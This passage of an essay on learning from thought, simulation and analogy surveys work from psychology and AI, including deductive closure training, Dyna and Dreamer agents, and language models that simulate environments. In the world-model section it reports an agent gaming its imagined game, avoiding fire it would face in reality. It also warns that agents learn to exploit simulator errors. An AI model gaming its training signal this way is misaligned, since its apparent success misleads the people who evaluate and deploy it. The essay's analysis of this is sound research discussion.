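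Children can benefit too. In *Learning from thought experiments in early childhood*, Bascandziev, Brod and colleagues (2025) worked with 70 children aged six to nine on the mistaken idea that heavier objects, rather than larger ones, push aside more water. Some of the children considered an extreme case meant to remind them that two objects can't be in the same place at once. Without any feedback, they did better than the others on both the problems they were learning from and quite different ones. But the researchers had chosen the extreme case for them.

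### An expert who found the contradiction himself

Clement (2009), in *The Role of Imagistic Simulation in Scientific Thought Experiments*, describes an expert in mathematics who needed no such help. Clement asked the expert to think aloud about a weight hanging on a spring. Would the spring stretch further if its coils were twice as wide, with the same wire and number of coils?

The mathematician guessed that it would, and compared the wire to a horizontal rod that bends under a weight, since a longer rod bends more. Then he noticed that a bending rod gets steeper towards its free end, so a spring that worked this way would have wider gaps between its lower coils. But he knew that real springs stretch evenly.

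He thought about this for nearly half an hour before he imagined a spring with hexagonal coils, and then one with square coils. He realised that pulling down on one side of the square would twist the side next to it. Twisting is the main reason a spring stretches. The square coil also resolved his difficulty, because the bending starts again at every corner, so the slope never builds up. He said his understanding had risen from "way, way down" to about 80%.

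This is very nearly a pure case of learning by thinking, because he was given only a question and worked out a cause he hadn't known about. But he was just one person, a trained scientist with a reliable memory of how springs look. The contradiction was also easier to find than the one in Bascandziev's study, because both beliefs were about the same spring. People who think about a ball in a train have no particular reason to recall what it feels like to stand on the Earth.

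### Training a model on a consistent set of its own claims

Language models also fail to connect things they have learned. A model fine-tuned on the sentence that Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence often can't say who Karen Lawrence's child is, although it could work this out easily with the sentence in its context. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, tried to fix this by training a model on the consequences of its own claims. The deductive closure of a set of beliefs is everything that follows from it. In the version without outside facts, the method works like this:

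1. The model writes a varied list of factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes statements that the claim implies and statements that contradict it.
3. It estimates the probability that each statement, including the original claim, is true.
4. A program looks at every way of marking the statements true or false. It discards the inconsistent ones, such as those that mark a claim true and its implication false, and picks the most probable of the rest.
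5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements marked true. For tests of fact-checking, they also train it to label the others as false.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the claim that bats are birds, 0.1 to its implication that bats have feathers, and 0.9 to the contradicting statement that bats are mammals. If the program marks the claim true, it must also mark the implication true and the contradicting statement false, which scores 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006. If it marks the claim false, it can mark the implication false and the contradicting statement true, which scores 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. The second score is higher, so the program rejects the claim, even though the model gave it a probability above 0.5.

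Steps 2 and 4 bring the model's related beliefs together and compare them, as Bascandziev's warning led people to do. Unlike the warning, the steps don't hint at which belief is right. The researchers gave the model a few examples of the task, but no source documents and no answer key for the claims it wrote. This makes the method a purer case of learning by thinking than STaR or any method in which a model rewrites documents.

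Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion weights that current ones far surpass. It had to judge whether claims about people, places and things were true:

| What the model trained on | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| No extra training, only a prompt with examples | 71.7% |
| Its own initial claims | 80.0% |
| Those claims and what it derived from them, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
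| The same, with the consistency step | 83.5% |

Deriving consequences helped only when the program also checked them for consistency. But training the model only on its initial claims produced most of the improvement, and the results varied too much between runs to show that the full method did better. Some of the gain may come from practice at labelling claims true or false.

The method also made it easier to add new facts. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on sentences that named celebrities' parents, its accuracy on the reversed questions was 2.2%. When the model also trained on the implications it had drawn from those sentences, that accuracy rose to 48.3%, but its accuracy on questions in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%.

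### Why a consistent set can still be false

A set of beliefs can be free of contradictions and still be entirely wrong. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, it may well also give 0.7 to the implication that an astronaut there could see it, and 0.3 to the statement that no building on Earth is visible from the Moon. Accepting the myth then scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and rejecting it scores 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. The program keeps the myth, and training reinforces both the myth and its consequence.

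A model can also become more consistent just by rejecting more claims. Akyürek and colleagues used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. In one pair, the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States or in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% before training to 19.2% afterwards, and the share in which it judged both correctly rose from 36.8% to 49.6%. But the accuracy figures imply that the share in which it called both false also rose, from about 18% to about 28%. The model is wrong about one claim in each of those pairs, but it doesn't contradict itself, because Zendaya could have grown up in France.

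A version trained only on contradictions called both claims true in 12% of pairs, the lowest rate of any version, and both false in about 37%. It judged both claims correctly slightly less often than the full method did.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that training of this kind improves a model's answers under certain conditions. The model's answers to related questions must be right with at least some probability p, and giving it a correct related answer must multiply its chance of answering the new question correctly by at least 1/p. If p is 0.9 and the model now answers correctly half the time, a correct related answer must raise that chance to about 56% or more. Both conditions concern whether answers are correct, and the proof leaves out the consistency step, so the guarantee depends on the model being mostly right to begin with.

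When a model's beliefs conflict, which ones it rejects depends on how confident it is and how many related statements it happens to write. Suppose a model gives a belief a probability of 0.8 and each of its implications 0.4. With three implications, the model keeps the belief, because the product of the probabilities is higher if all the statements are true (0.051) than if all are false (0.043). With four, it rejects the belief, because the products are 0.020 and 0.026. It would do so even if the four were the same implication in different words, because multiplying the probabilities treats each one as separate evidence.

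When developers update a model, they decide for themselves that the new fact is true and discard whatever conflicts with it. The method therefore works as well for false claims as for true ones. Many tests of updating use invented claims, such as that country music originated in the United Kingdom, and a model does well on them by inferring what else would be true if the claim were true. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use the same technique to make a model better at producing misinformation.

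Confidence also seems to have determined which beliefs Bascandziev's participants kept. Those who revised their answers mostly moved towards the beliefs they held more firmly, about forces on their own bodies. This improved their physics because a lifetime of standing, walking and riding in vehicles had made those beliefs accurate. Confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Aristotle's followers were also confident in beliefs that were wrong.

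## Mental simulation and training on imagined experience

Bascandziev's participants knew more about forces on their own bodies than about forces on a ball. In 1999, the psychologists Daniel Schwartz and John Black found an even wider gap between what people can do and what they can say. They asked people to imagine two cylindrical glasses of the same height, one narrow and one wide, filled with water to the same level. They then asked whether the water would start to pour from both glasses at the same angle and, if not, which glass would have to tilt further.

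The narrow glass has to be tilted further before the water pours. Lombrozo reports that only 18.8% of participants got this right when Schwartz and Black asked them outright. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%, so most people had a wrong belief about the glasses rather than just being unsure. But when participants closed their eyes and tilted each glass until they thought imaginary water would begin to pour, all of them tilted the narrow one further.

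The correct answer follows from some geometry. Suppose a glass is H high and D across, and the water stands at height h, at least halfway up. As the glass tilts, the water climbs one side and drops on the other, and it reaches the rim when

tan(angle) = 2(H − h) / D.

Water in a glass 12 cm high and filled to 8 cm reaches the rim at a tilt of about 63 degrees if the glass is 4 cm across and 45 degrees if it is 8 cm across. People who imagined the tilt with their eyes closed presumably did not calculate these angles.

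Schwartz and Black also tried rectangular and cone-shaped cups, and again people tilted much more accurately than they judged. In a later experiment, people pictured the motion without holding a glass or moving their hands. Their answers were still more accurate than explicit judgments. Aronowitz and Lombrozo note in *Learning through Simulation* (2020) that imagining the movement was more reliable than purely visual imagery. These are cases of mental simulation, in which people answer a question by imagining a process and noting the result.

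### When a belief spoils the simulation

The people who tilted correctly may not have learned anything. *Representational Permeability and Physical Imagery* (Schwartz, 1997) describes experiments in which people held an empty glass with a black line marking the water level. Some tilted the glasses first and did so correctly, but then gave the wrong answer about which would pour sooner. Others answered first and got both the answer and the tilting wrong.

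So a person can run a simulation that contains the answer and still not learn it. Participants tilted one glass at a time and may never have compared the two angles. In the other group, stating the belief was enough to change what participants imagined, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to correct a belief by imagining what would happen.

Beliefs can also improve a simulation. Schwartz asked people to imagine that the glasses held either water or molasses. They tilted the molasses further, which is correct because it flows more slowly, but afterwards they said that both liquids should need the same tilt. Schwartz distinguishes between building the imagined scene and setting it in motion. Knowing that molasses is thick helps people build the scene, but a belief about how the scene will end dictates a result that should come from the imagined motion.

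What people feel also affects what they imagine. Weights in the bottoms of the glasses made people stop tilting too early. When people held a glass on its side and imagined that it was upright, they could picture the water well at first. If they then had to tilt the glass against gravity, they could no longer picture it well and became very inaccurate. Tilting in imagination alone gave the same angles as tilting by hand.

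### Practising a skill in the mind

Athletes use simulation for a different purpose. They rehearse a movement in their minds again and again, hoping to perform it better later. An earlier meta-analysis, which *The Representation of Motor (Inter)action, States of Action, and Learning* summarises, put the average benefit of mental practice at d = 0.53, compared with 0.78 for physical practice. (d is on the same scale as Hedges' g.)

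Later estimates vary a good deal. Toth, McNeill and colleagues (2020), in *Does mental practice still enhance performance?*, repeated that analysis with 37 newer studies. After adjusting for publication bias, they found a correlation of 0.131 between mental practice and performance, or a d of only about 0.26. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Imagery Practice on Athletes' Performance*, pooled 86 randomised trials with 3,593 athletes and found an effect of 0.50, but they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. More than 80% of the trials didn't mention blinding, many were small, and there were signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished. Of the 28 kinds of performance they examined, only agility, muscle strength, tennis and soccer showed a reliable benefit.

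The evidence from basketball has similar problems. Shan, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Effects of imagery practice on basketball-related skills and psychological outcomes*, found a benefit of 0.89 for free throws, where the player stands still and nobody interferes. For three-point shots and free throws under time pressure, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether imagery helped.

Mental practice probably helps, and the corrected figure of about 0.26 seems a safer estimate than the larger ones. But learning by thinking may account for only part of that effect. Many of these athletes kept training physically, so they could compare what they had imagined with what happened on the court. Imagining success may also make people more confident or motivated, which could improve their performance without improving their knowledge of the movement.

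### A physics engine or a set of rules

Researchers disagree about how people imagine physical events. In 2013, Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people have something like a video game's physics engine, the software that works out roughly how objects move and collide. Someone looking at a tower of blocks knows only roughly where each block is, so on this account they simulate what will happen several times, starting with the blocks in slightly different positions. If the tower falls in four simulations out of five, they think it will probably fall. Battaglia and colleagues found that a noisy simulation of this kind matched people's judgments more closely than exact physics did.

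Eye movements provide some further evidence. Lombrozo describes research in which people watched one ball knock another into a target and judged whether the first had caused the second to get there. Their eyes followed the path the second ball would have taken if nothing had hit it, which suggests they were simulating an event that never happened.

The main evidence against the physics engine is that people make systematic mistakes about quite ordinary things:

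- They overestimate how much an object's mass affects how fast it falls. According to *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, they do this even with real objects that they can pick up.
- They misunderstand what mirrors reflect, whether they are looking at a drawing or a real mirror.
- They often expect an object that has been moving along a curved path to keep curving once it is free.
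- Some expect the surface of the water in a tilted glass to tilt with the glass, as Tenney et al. (2026) describe, although it stays level.
- They can't tell strong knots from weak ones. *Tangled Physics* compares the reef knot, which sailors rely on, with the nearly identical grief knot, which often comes apart by itself.

Supporters of simulation have answers to some of this. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* notes that in many of the classic studies, most people, or at least the largest group, gave answers that roughly agreed with Newtonian physics. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* attributes the mistake about curved paths partly to how experimenters asked the question, and considers people's predictions nearly optimal for most purposes. How the task is posed does matter. When Kevin Smith and colleagues asked people to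 draw the path of a ball cut loose from a pendulum, many drew it wrongly, but people were much better at placing a bucket to catch it. Schwartz and Black found much the same with the glasses.

Shortcuts would also cause a mental physics engine to make mistakes. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that simplified simulations can reproduce the errors people make. This helps the theory fit the evidence but makes the theory harder to test, since a suitable shortcut might explain almost any error after the fact. Rules could also explain people's successes, if they were general enough to cover many different scenes.

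In 2020, Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that people sometimes rated two physical events happening together as more likely than one of them happening at all. This is harder for a pure simulation theory to explain, because someone who ran a simulation many times and counted the results could never reach that conclusion, since every run with both events is also a run with each of them.

People probably use both simulation and rules, as they did in Hegarty's gear problems. For learning by thinking, it matters more that people often can't tell which of these produced their answer. *When it all falls down* describes a "mental physics engine" by what it produces, such as predictions with some degree of confidence, and leaves open whether it works by simulation, by rules or by a mixture of the two.

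### Why simulation is neither observation nor inference

Aronowitz and Lombrozo base their theory of simulation on this. They argue that someone can learn from a simulation without being able to say which stored information, or which part of the process, produced the result (the attribution question) or what justifies believing it (the warrant question).

Someone who uses a formula to work out the angle at which water will pour from a glass can say which premises the answer depends on and check them, but someone who imagines tilting the glass usually can't. The imagined result might come from memories of pouring drinks, from visual imagination or from some kind of spatial reasoning. Aronowitz and Lombrozo therefore don't count the simulation as an inference. By their definition, people making an inference must be responsive to the connection between premises and conclusion, even if they can't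 put it into words.

They don't count it as observation either. A golfer who imagines a swing sees where the ball should go according to their current understanding of the swing, not where a real swing would send it.

Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue against the idea that simulation combines observation and inference, with people observing what their imagination produces and then inferring that the world behaves the same way. This inference would require people to know why their imagination is reliable, they reply, and most have no idea. They also find it odd to suppose that one part of the mind watches another.

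Their reply is not entirely convincing. They grant that people who accept what they see can learn from it without being able to prove that their eyes are reliable. Someone who accepts an imagined result is doing something similar. How much simulation differs from observation then depends on how readily we credit people with knowing their sources. Whatever we call the process, people often can't say where an imagined result came from, which makes it hard to know when to trust one.

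### Simulating again and again

According to Aronowitz and Lombrozo, people can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the simulation with changes. Someone who isn't sure why the wide glass poured first can imagine both glasses nearly full and then nearly empty. If the wide one pours first both times, the water level doesn't explain the difference. The person now knows something about the simulation that a single run didn't reveal, and can state it, question it and compare it with other things they know.

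Scientists do the same with computers. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe physicists testing the Bose–Hubbard model, a theory of how certain particles behave in a lattice. A 2004 experiment in Zurich seemed to conflict with the model. Other physicists then simulated what the experiment should show if the model was true, and the results looked like the ones from Zurich. The Zurich observation now supported the model, even though nobody had repeated the experiment.

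Aronowitz and Lombrozo go further and say that repeated simulation trains the simulator, making its simulations more accurate. Their golf example shows the limits of this. Suppose a golfer's imagined shots typically scatter by 5 metres and are also biased 3 metres to the left of where the ball would really land. Averaging 100 imagined swings reduces the random error to about half a metre, but the 3-metre bias remains however many swings the golfer imagines. To discover the bias, the golfer has to hit a real ball and notice that it landed to the right of the imagined one.

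Real swings alone wouldn't reveal the fault in the golfer's imagination either, because there would be nothing to compare them with. Simulation helps correct the fault by making a prediction explicit, which observation then shows to be wrong. Other knowledge can sometimes replace the observation. Clement's mathematician rejected his bending-rod model of a spring because he remembered how real springs stretch. A golfer who has never watched where a ball lands has no such memory.

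By repeatedly simulating events, people can learn more about how they imagine the world without outside information, but they need outside information to compare the imagined world with if they are to make it more accurate.

### Dyna's imagined steps

Computer scientists have built programs that learn from imagined experience since about 1990, when Richard Sutton introduced Dyna. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. An agent using Dyna repeats these steps:

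1. It takes a real action and records the reward and the new situation.
2. It adjusts its estimate of how good that action was.
3. It updates its world model, a learned predictor of what each action leads to.
4. It picks some situations and actions it has met before, asks the world model what would happen, and adjusts its estimates as if it had really happened.

To see what the fourth step adds, suppose five rooms stand in a row and the agent gets a reward of 1 for leaving the fifth. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. The agent walks through all five rooms once. Without imagined steps, it learns only that leaving the fifth room is worth 1, because it didn't yet know about the reward when it left the earlier rooms. On a second walk, it learns that leaving the fourth room is worth 0.9. It doesn't learn anything about the value of leaving the first room until the fifth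 walk.

An agent with a world model needs only one walk to learn the value of moving on from each room. It knows which room follows which, so it can imagine going from the fourth room to the fifth, then from the third to the fourth, and so on. It works out that moving on is worth 0.9 in the fourth room, 0.81 in the third, 0.729 in the second and 0.656 in the first. Like the learner with the ring of names, it has turned stored links into answers it can use at once, without any new information.

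Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect in a small maze. An agent that took no imagined steps needed about 25 trips to find a nearly ideal route. With 5 imagined steps for every real one, it needed about 5 trips, and with 50 it needed about 3.

They also show what happens when the world model is wrong. In one maze, a shortcut opened after the agent had learned a longer route. The ordinary Dyna agent never found it. Its world model contained no shortcut, so every imagined trip confirmed that the longer route was best, and the agent had little reason to explore. An agent whose model contains a path that doesn't exist tends to correct the mistake, because it tries to take the path and runs into a wall. So an agent that acts in the real world is likely to find out when its model is too optimistic, but may never find out when it is too pessimistic.

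### Learning from states that never occurred

Small errors also build up when a model imagines several steps ahead, as they did when the learner chained unreliable links around the ring. In 2014, Erik Talvitie introduced Hallucinated Replay, which trains a model to recover from these errors. Aronowitz and Lombrozo use it as their main example of self-training.

Suppose an agent in state S0 expects action A1 to take it to S1, and A2 to take it from there to a reward. Instead, A1 takes it to a different state, S1\*, and A2 then takes it to Sr\*, without the expected reward. Ordinary training corrects the model's predictions for S0 and S1\*, both of which the agent has visited. Hallucinated Replay also corrects the prediction for S1, which the agent has never visited, by teaching the model that A2 leads from there to Sr\* as well.

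This can help the model, although it looks like teaching it something false and S1 may not be a possible state of the environment. The model is likely to predict S1 again, and when it does, it will now return to predicting what really happens next, so the error won't ruin all its later predictions. Aronowitz and Lombrozo report that the method isn't better in general but succeeds in some settings where similar methods trained on the same data struggle.

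Hallucinated Replay gets more out of each real observation, but it still needs one. The imagined state can be corrected only because the agent actually reached Sr\*. In this respect, the method supports the lesson of the golf swing more than the idea that simulation can improve itself.

### Agents that train inside a learned world

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next in an environment. They recorded random play in a video game where the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters, and trained the network on the recordings. The agent practised in the network's simulation of the game and then played the real one.

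At first, the agent learned to cheat by moving in a way that stopped the imagined monsters from ever firing. With the world model at its most predictable setting, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imagined game but 193 in the real one, slightly worse than moving at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the imagined game more random so that the agent couldn't rely on tricks like this. At the best setting, the agent survived for an average of 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one.

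An agent can exploit errors in its world model without intending to. Training favours actions that score well, whether they do so because they are good or because the model is wrong. The harder the agent trains, the more likely it is to find the errors. This makes imagined experience riskier for the agent than for a golfer with a biased imagination, since the golfer isn't searching for swings that work only in the mind.

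Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed this approach in a series of agents called Dreamer. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, compresses what the agent sees into an internal state and learns to predict later states and rewards. The agent practises on imagined sequences, which are kept short to limit how far errors can build up, then goes back to the real environment to collect more experience. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, a task that takes a long series of steps such as finding iron and making the right tools.

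DreamerV3 keeps returning to the real game, so it keeps making new observations. Dreamer 4, from September 2025, is more relevant to learning by thinking because it learned Minecraft without playing the real game. Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained its world model on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, then trained the agent by trial and error inside the world model. In the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and found diamonds in 0.7%. The diamond rate is low, but finding one can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and agents trained only to imitate the recordings did worse.

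If we count only what happened after the world model learned from the recordings, the practice is close to a pure case of learning by thinking, because the agent improved at the game with no new observations of it. The recordings already contained the relevant information about how Minecraft works, and practice in the imagined game turned it into a form the agent could act on. Dreamer 4 could not discover errors by acting in the real game, but its training kept it fairly close to what human players do, which made it less likely to reach situations that the world model predicts badly.

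A world model can predict well without having learned how things work. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that most current world models are trained mainly to predict, and can succeed by picking up correlations that fail when familiar parts occur in new combinations. An agent in training looks for new combinations of actions, so it is likely to run into these failures. Programs that play themselves at board games avoid the problem, because the rules of the game are a perfect simulator.

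### Language models that play the environment

Language models can also supply the imagined experience, by writing what a website, a search engine or a customer would do next. This is useful to developers because an agent learning to shop online by trial and error would otherwise need thousands of attempts on real sites, which would be slow and expensive and might place real orders.

ZeroSearch, a method from 2025, trains a language model to use a search engine by simulating one. When the model sends a query, a second language model writes the documents that a search might return. It writes both useful and deliberately poor documents, and the share of poor ones grows as training goes on. The developers reported that a simulator with 7 billion parameters trained models about as well as a real search engine did, and that one with 14 billion trained them better than the real search engine.

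The searcher could learn from invented documents, even false ones, because it was learning how to search, including how to phrase a query and when to ignore a result. But this was far from learning from imagined experience alone, since an answer key determined which attempts earned a reward and the simulator was given the correct answer when it wrote the documents.

Other projects have simulated more complicated environments. In DreamGym (2025), a language model reasons about what an agent's action would change and then describes the new state of the environment. In some settings, agents trained only on these descriptions did as well as agents trained with standard methods in the real environment. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a reasoning model simulated the tools and databases that a customer-service agent would use. Smaller open models trained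 this way did better than GPT-4o on a test of customer-service tasks.

These results show that language models can simulate many everyday environments well enough to help train agents. They provide less evidence about whether a model can teach itself. The simulator is often a different and stronger model than the learner, and it may have learned from real examples of the environment, so it can give the learner new information. A cleaner experiment would use the same weights for the simulator and the learner, provide no examples or answer key, and then test the agent in the real environment.

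The fireball game suggests what could go wrong. A simulated shop assistant may agree to a refund that a real one would refuse, or a simulated program may report success after a command that would have failed in reality. An agent that trains for long enough will learn to rely on whatever the simulator wrongly allows. Developers can reduce the risk by having a language model write an ordinary program that keeps track of orders, accounts and files, so that information from ten steps earlier isn't lost. The program will still contain any mistaken assumptions the language model wrote into it.

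### Words, pictures and movements

Schwartz's participants had the right answer in a form they couldn't put into words. This might be an important difference from language models, which seem to have only words to simulate with. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that there is far more to intelligence than language, although he considers language a unique tool for human thinking.

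Even people, though, may get some of the benefit of imagining a movement by rehearsing it in words. *The comparison between motor imagery and verbal rehearsal* describes an experiment in which 30 people learned a sequence of foot movements. Ten imagined making the movements for five weeks, ten silently repeated the names of the foot positions, and ten did no mental practice. Those who imagined the movements gained significantly more speed than those who did no mental practice, and those who repeated the names also tended to improve more. With ten people in each group, the study is too small to show whether imagining is better than naming, but it suggests that verbal practice has some use for a physical skill.

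Language models can also simulate in the nonverbal calculations that produce each word, not only in the words of a chain of thought. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it the board. They found that they could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. The model was therefore keeping track of the board as it predicted moves.

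Many newer models also work with images and video. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To move an object, it predicts the results of several possible movements and chooses the one that comes closest to the goal. It makes these predictions in an internal representation, without words, and it worked in laboratories that were not in its training data. This kind of planning is fairly close to what people do when they imagine tilting a glass, though the model has no muscles or sense of weight.

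Video models can sometimes solve problems by generating a video of the solution. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture of a maze and had it show the way through. It often succeeded, although nobody had trained it specifically for mazes. In *Visual Planning* (2025), a model that planned routes by producing a series of images, with no text, did better than models that planned in words.

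But a convincing video can still get the physics wrong. In early 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues compared generated videos with films of real physical events and found that how realistic a model's videos looked had little to do with how well they predicted what happened. Video models have improved since then, but the result still shows that looking realistic is a poor test of a simulation's accuracy, both for people who watch it and for a model that might train on it.

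"Only in words" therefore fairly described what early chatbots wrote, but it doesn't describe what current AI systems can do. People may still have one advantage over a model that has only watched videos. They tilt real glasses all their lives, and each spill corrects their sense of how water moves. The model has seen many spills but hasn't caused any, so it has had less chance to learn where its own predictions fail. Robots and agents that act in the world can narrow that gap, but they do it by making new observations.

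A person or model can also run the right kind of simulation and then not use the result. Schwartz's participants gave the wrong answer just after tilting the glasses correctly. A model that can generate an accurate video of two glasses might likewise give the wrong answer in text, if its training never connected its videos to its text answers. Developers could test this by asking the model to answer the same question in video and in text. If the video is right and the text is wrong, training the model to answer in words from its own videos might teach it something new without any new observation, but the same training would also teach it the mistakes in any videos that are wrong.

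## Analogy and comparison between things already known

The people who tilted imaginary glasses correctly didn't use the result when they answered in words. People also overlook useful knowledge because they learned it in a different setting. To apply it, they usually need an analogy, in which they match the relations in a familiar case (the source) to those in another case (the target) and infer something new about the target.

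### Matching relations

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, explains which parts of a source people carry over. An attribute describes one thing, as in LARGE(x), and a relation connects two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation connects other relations, as when one collision causes another. Someone who draws an analogy pairs the things in the source with things in the target, then follows three rules:

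1. Drop the attributes.
2. Try to keep the relations.
3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.

When people compare an atom to the solar system, the nucleus stands for the sun and the electrons for the planets. They don't infer that the nucleus is yellow, because colour is an attribute of the sun, not a relation between the sun and the planets. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over, because mass, unlike temperature, is connected to attraction and orbits.

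Lombrozo uses the example of Darwin's comparison of selective breeding with evolution, which works in the same way. The breeder's pigeons correspond to a wild species, and the breeder to the struggle to survive.

| Breeding pigeons (source) | Life in the wild (target) |
|---|---|
| Young birds differ from one another, partly by accident | Young animals differ from one another, partly by accident |
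| Birds pass some of these differences on | Animals pass some of these differences on |
| The breeder lets only some birds reproduce | The struggle to survive lets only some animals reproduce |
| Repeated over generations, this causes the breed to change | Repeated over generations, this causes the species to change |

The last row is a higher-order relation because it links the other three to something they cause together. It is also the main thing the analogy adds. Anyone could see that wild animals vary and that many die young, but the source suggests what happens when both are true for long enough.

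The analogy also falsely suggests that nature selects with a result in mind. A breeder does choose birds this way, and because the intention is part of the causal system, Gentner's rules would carry it over too. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at the theory independently, urged Darwin in 1866 to drop the term "natural selection" because readers took it to imply that someone was choosing. Structure mapping therefore produces possible conclusions, which the thinker has to check against what else is known about the target.

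### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether students could solve a problem using a story from a different field. In the problem, a patient has a stomach tumour that a doctor can't operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

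In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it have mines that a large force would set off. Small groups can pass safely, so the general sends them down different roads, and they reach the fortress at the same time.

| What students received before or with the problem | Gave the converging solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| The story, which they could reread, and a hint to use it | 76% |
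| The story, memorised along with two irrelevant ones, and no hint | 20% |
| The same three stories and a hint that one might help | 92% |
| The story, memorised alone, and no hint | 41% |
| The same students after a hint | 76% |

The students who had memorised three stories remembered the fortress story equally well with or without the hint, recalling about 33 of its 43 points. Yet 12 of the 15 who got no hint said it hadn't occurred to them to use any of the stories. Two of the three who found the solution said the same, so perhaps only one student had noticed the analogy.

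These groups were small, but the pattern has held up. Pedone and colleagues (2001), summarising the 1980 work and a 1983 follow-up, report that about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% with the story, and roughly another 50% after a hint to use it. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt also found that the hint made a significant difference.

So people often know something that would help them but fail to retrieve it. Once they think of the story, most can work out how it maps onto the problem. Students who worked on the tumour problem before reading the story were no more likely to notice the analogy as they read.

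In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 45 students tried to solve the general's problem themselves. Twenty-two suggested sending small groups down different roads. Nine of those 22 then found the converging-rays solution, compared with three of the other 23. This is closer to learning by thinking, since the students worked out the solution they later transferred. But the experimenters still supplied the general's problem and suggested using it, and good problem solvers might have done better on both tasks anyway.

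The students also transferred bad ideas. Some had the general send small groups down a single road, one after another. These students were more likely than the others to suggest spreading the rays out over time (42% compared with 14%), which can't work because the tumour and the healthy tissue would still receive the same treatment.

### What brings a case to mind

A new situation usually reminds people of things that resemble it on the surface. Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino showed this in 2015 with memories formed outside the laboratory. They asked people who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park* to think of a persuasive analogy for a new situation. 70% used the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the two shared only underlying relations.

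This makes it puzzling that scientists seem to draw distant analogies so often. Goldwater and colleagues (2021) point out this conflict between the historical record and the laboratory evidence, and suggest that the famous cases may not be typical. Histories of science also record the analogies that worked and miss those that nobody thought of. But expertise seems to make it easier to retrieve cases by their underlying relations.

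Comparing two examples is the best-established way to help people apply a known solution to a new problem. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983), students who read one story gained little from summarising it or reading a statement of its principle. Students who read two stories with the same principle and described how they were alike often worked out a general schema, such as "when one large force would do harm, use several small ones from different directions". Those with better schemas were more likely to solve the tumour problem. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) extended this work to find out when several examples help.

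A schema might help by changing how people see later situations, or it might itself be easier to match with other cases. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, separated these explanations by testing recall of older memories. If comparing only changes how people take in new situations, it shouldn't help them recall something they stored years earlier.

Researchers gave 124 management consultants two accounts of negotiations that ended in a contingent contract, an agreement whose terms depend on a future event. For example, a buyer and a seller who disagree about whether goods will arrive on time can agree that the price will be lower if the goods are late. About half the consultants described the parallels between the two cases, and the others described each case separately. All then tried to recall an example of the same principle, preferably from their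 own experience.

The consultants who compared the cases were more likely to recall a full example (55%, against 35% of the others). They were also more likely to use the principle in a practice negotiation afterwards, where 59% of their pairs agreed on a contingent contract, compared with 33% of the other pairs. The consultants who studied the cases separately read them on consecutive pages, but only 17% mentioned any link between them. In a later experiment with business students, studying two cases separately was no better than studying one.

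A simple calculation shows how stripping away detail can help someone find an old memory. Suppose a case consists of four relations and six surface details. One memory shares all four relations and has six different details. Another shares five details and only one relation, and has four elements of its own. Measure similarity as the number of shared elements divided by the number of distinct elements in the two together:

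| What the person searches memory with | Similarity to the analogous memory | Similarity to the lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| The whole case | 4/16 = 0.25 | 6/14 = 0.43 |
| Only its four relations | 4/10 = 0.40 | 1/13 = 0.08 |

A person who thinks about the whole case recalls a memory that resembles it on the surface. If the same person thinks only about the relations in the case, they recall the useful memory instead, although nothing in their memory has changed.

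Some of the consultants may have invented their examples to fit the principle. Gentner and colleagues argue against this because the examples from sources they could verify matched the principle most often. Comparing also helped in two further experiments, in which they supplied the earlier cases themselves.

### Separating the thinking from the examples

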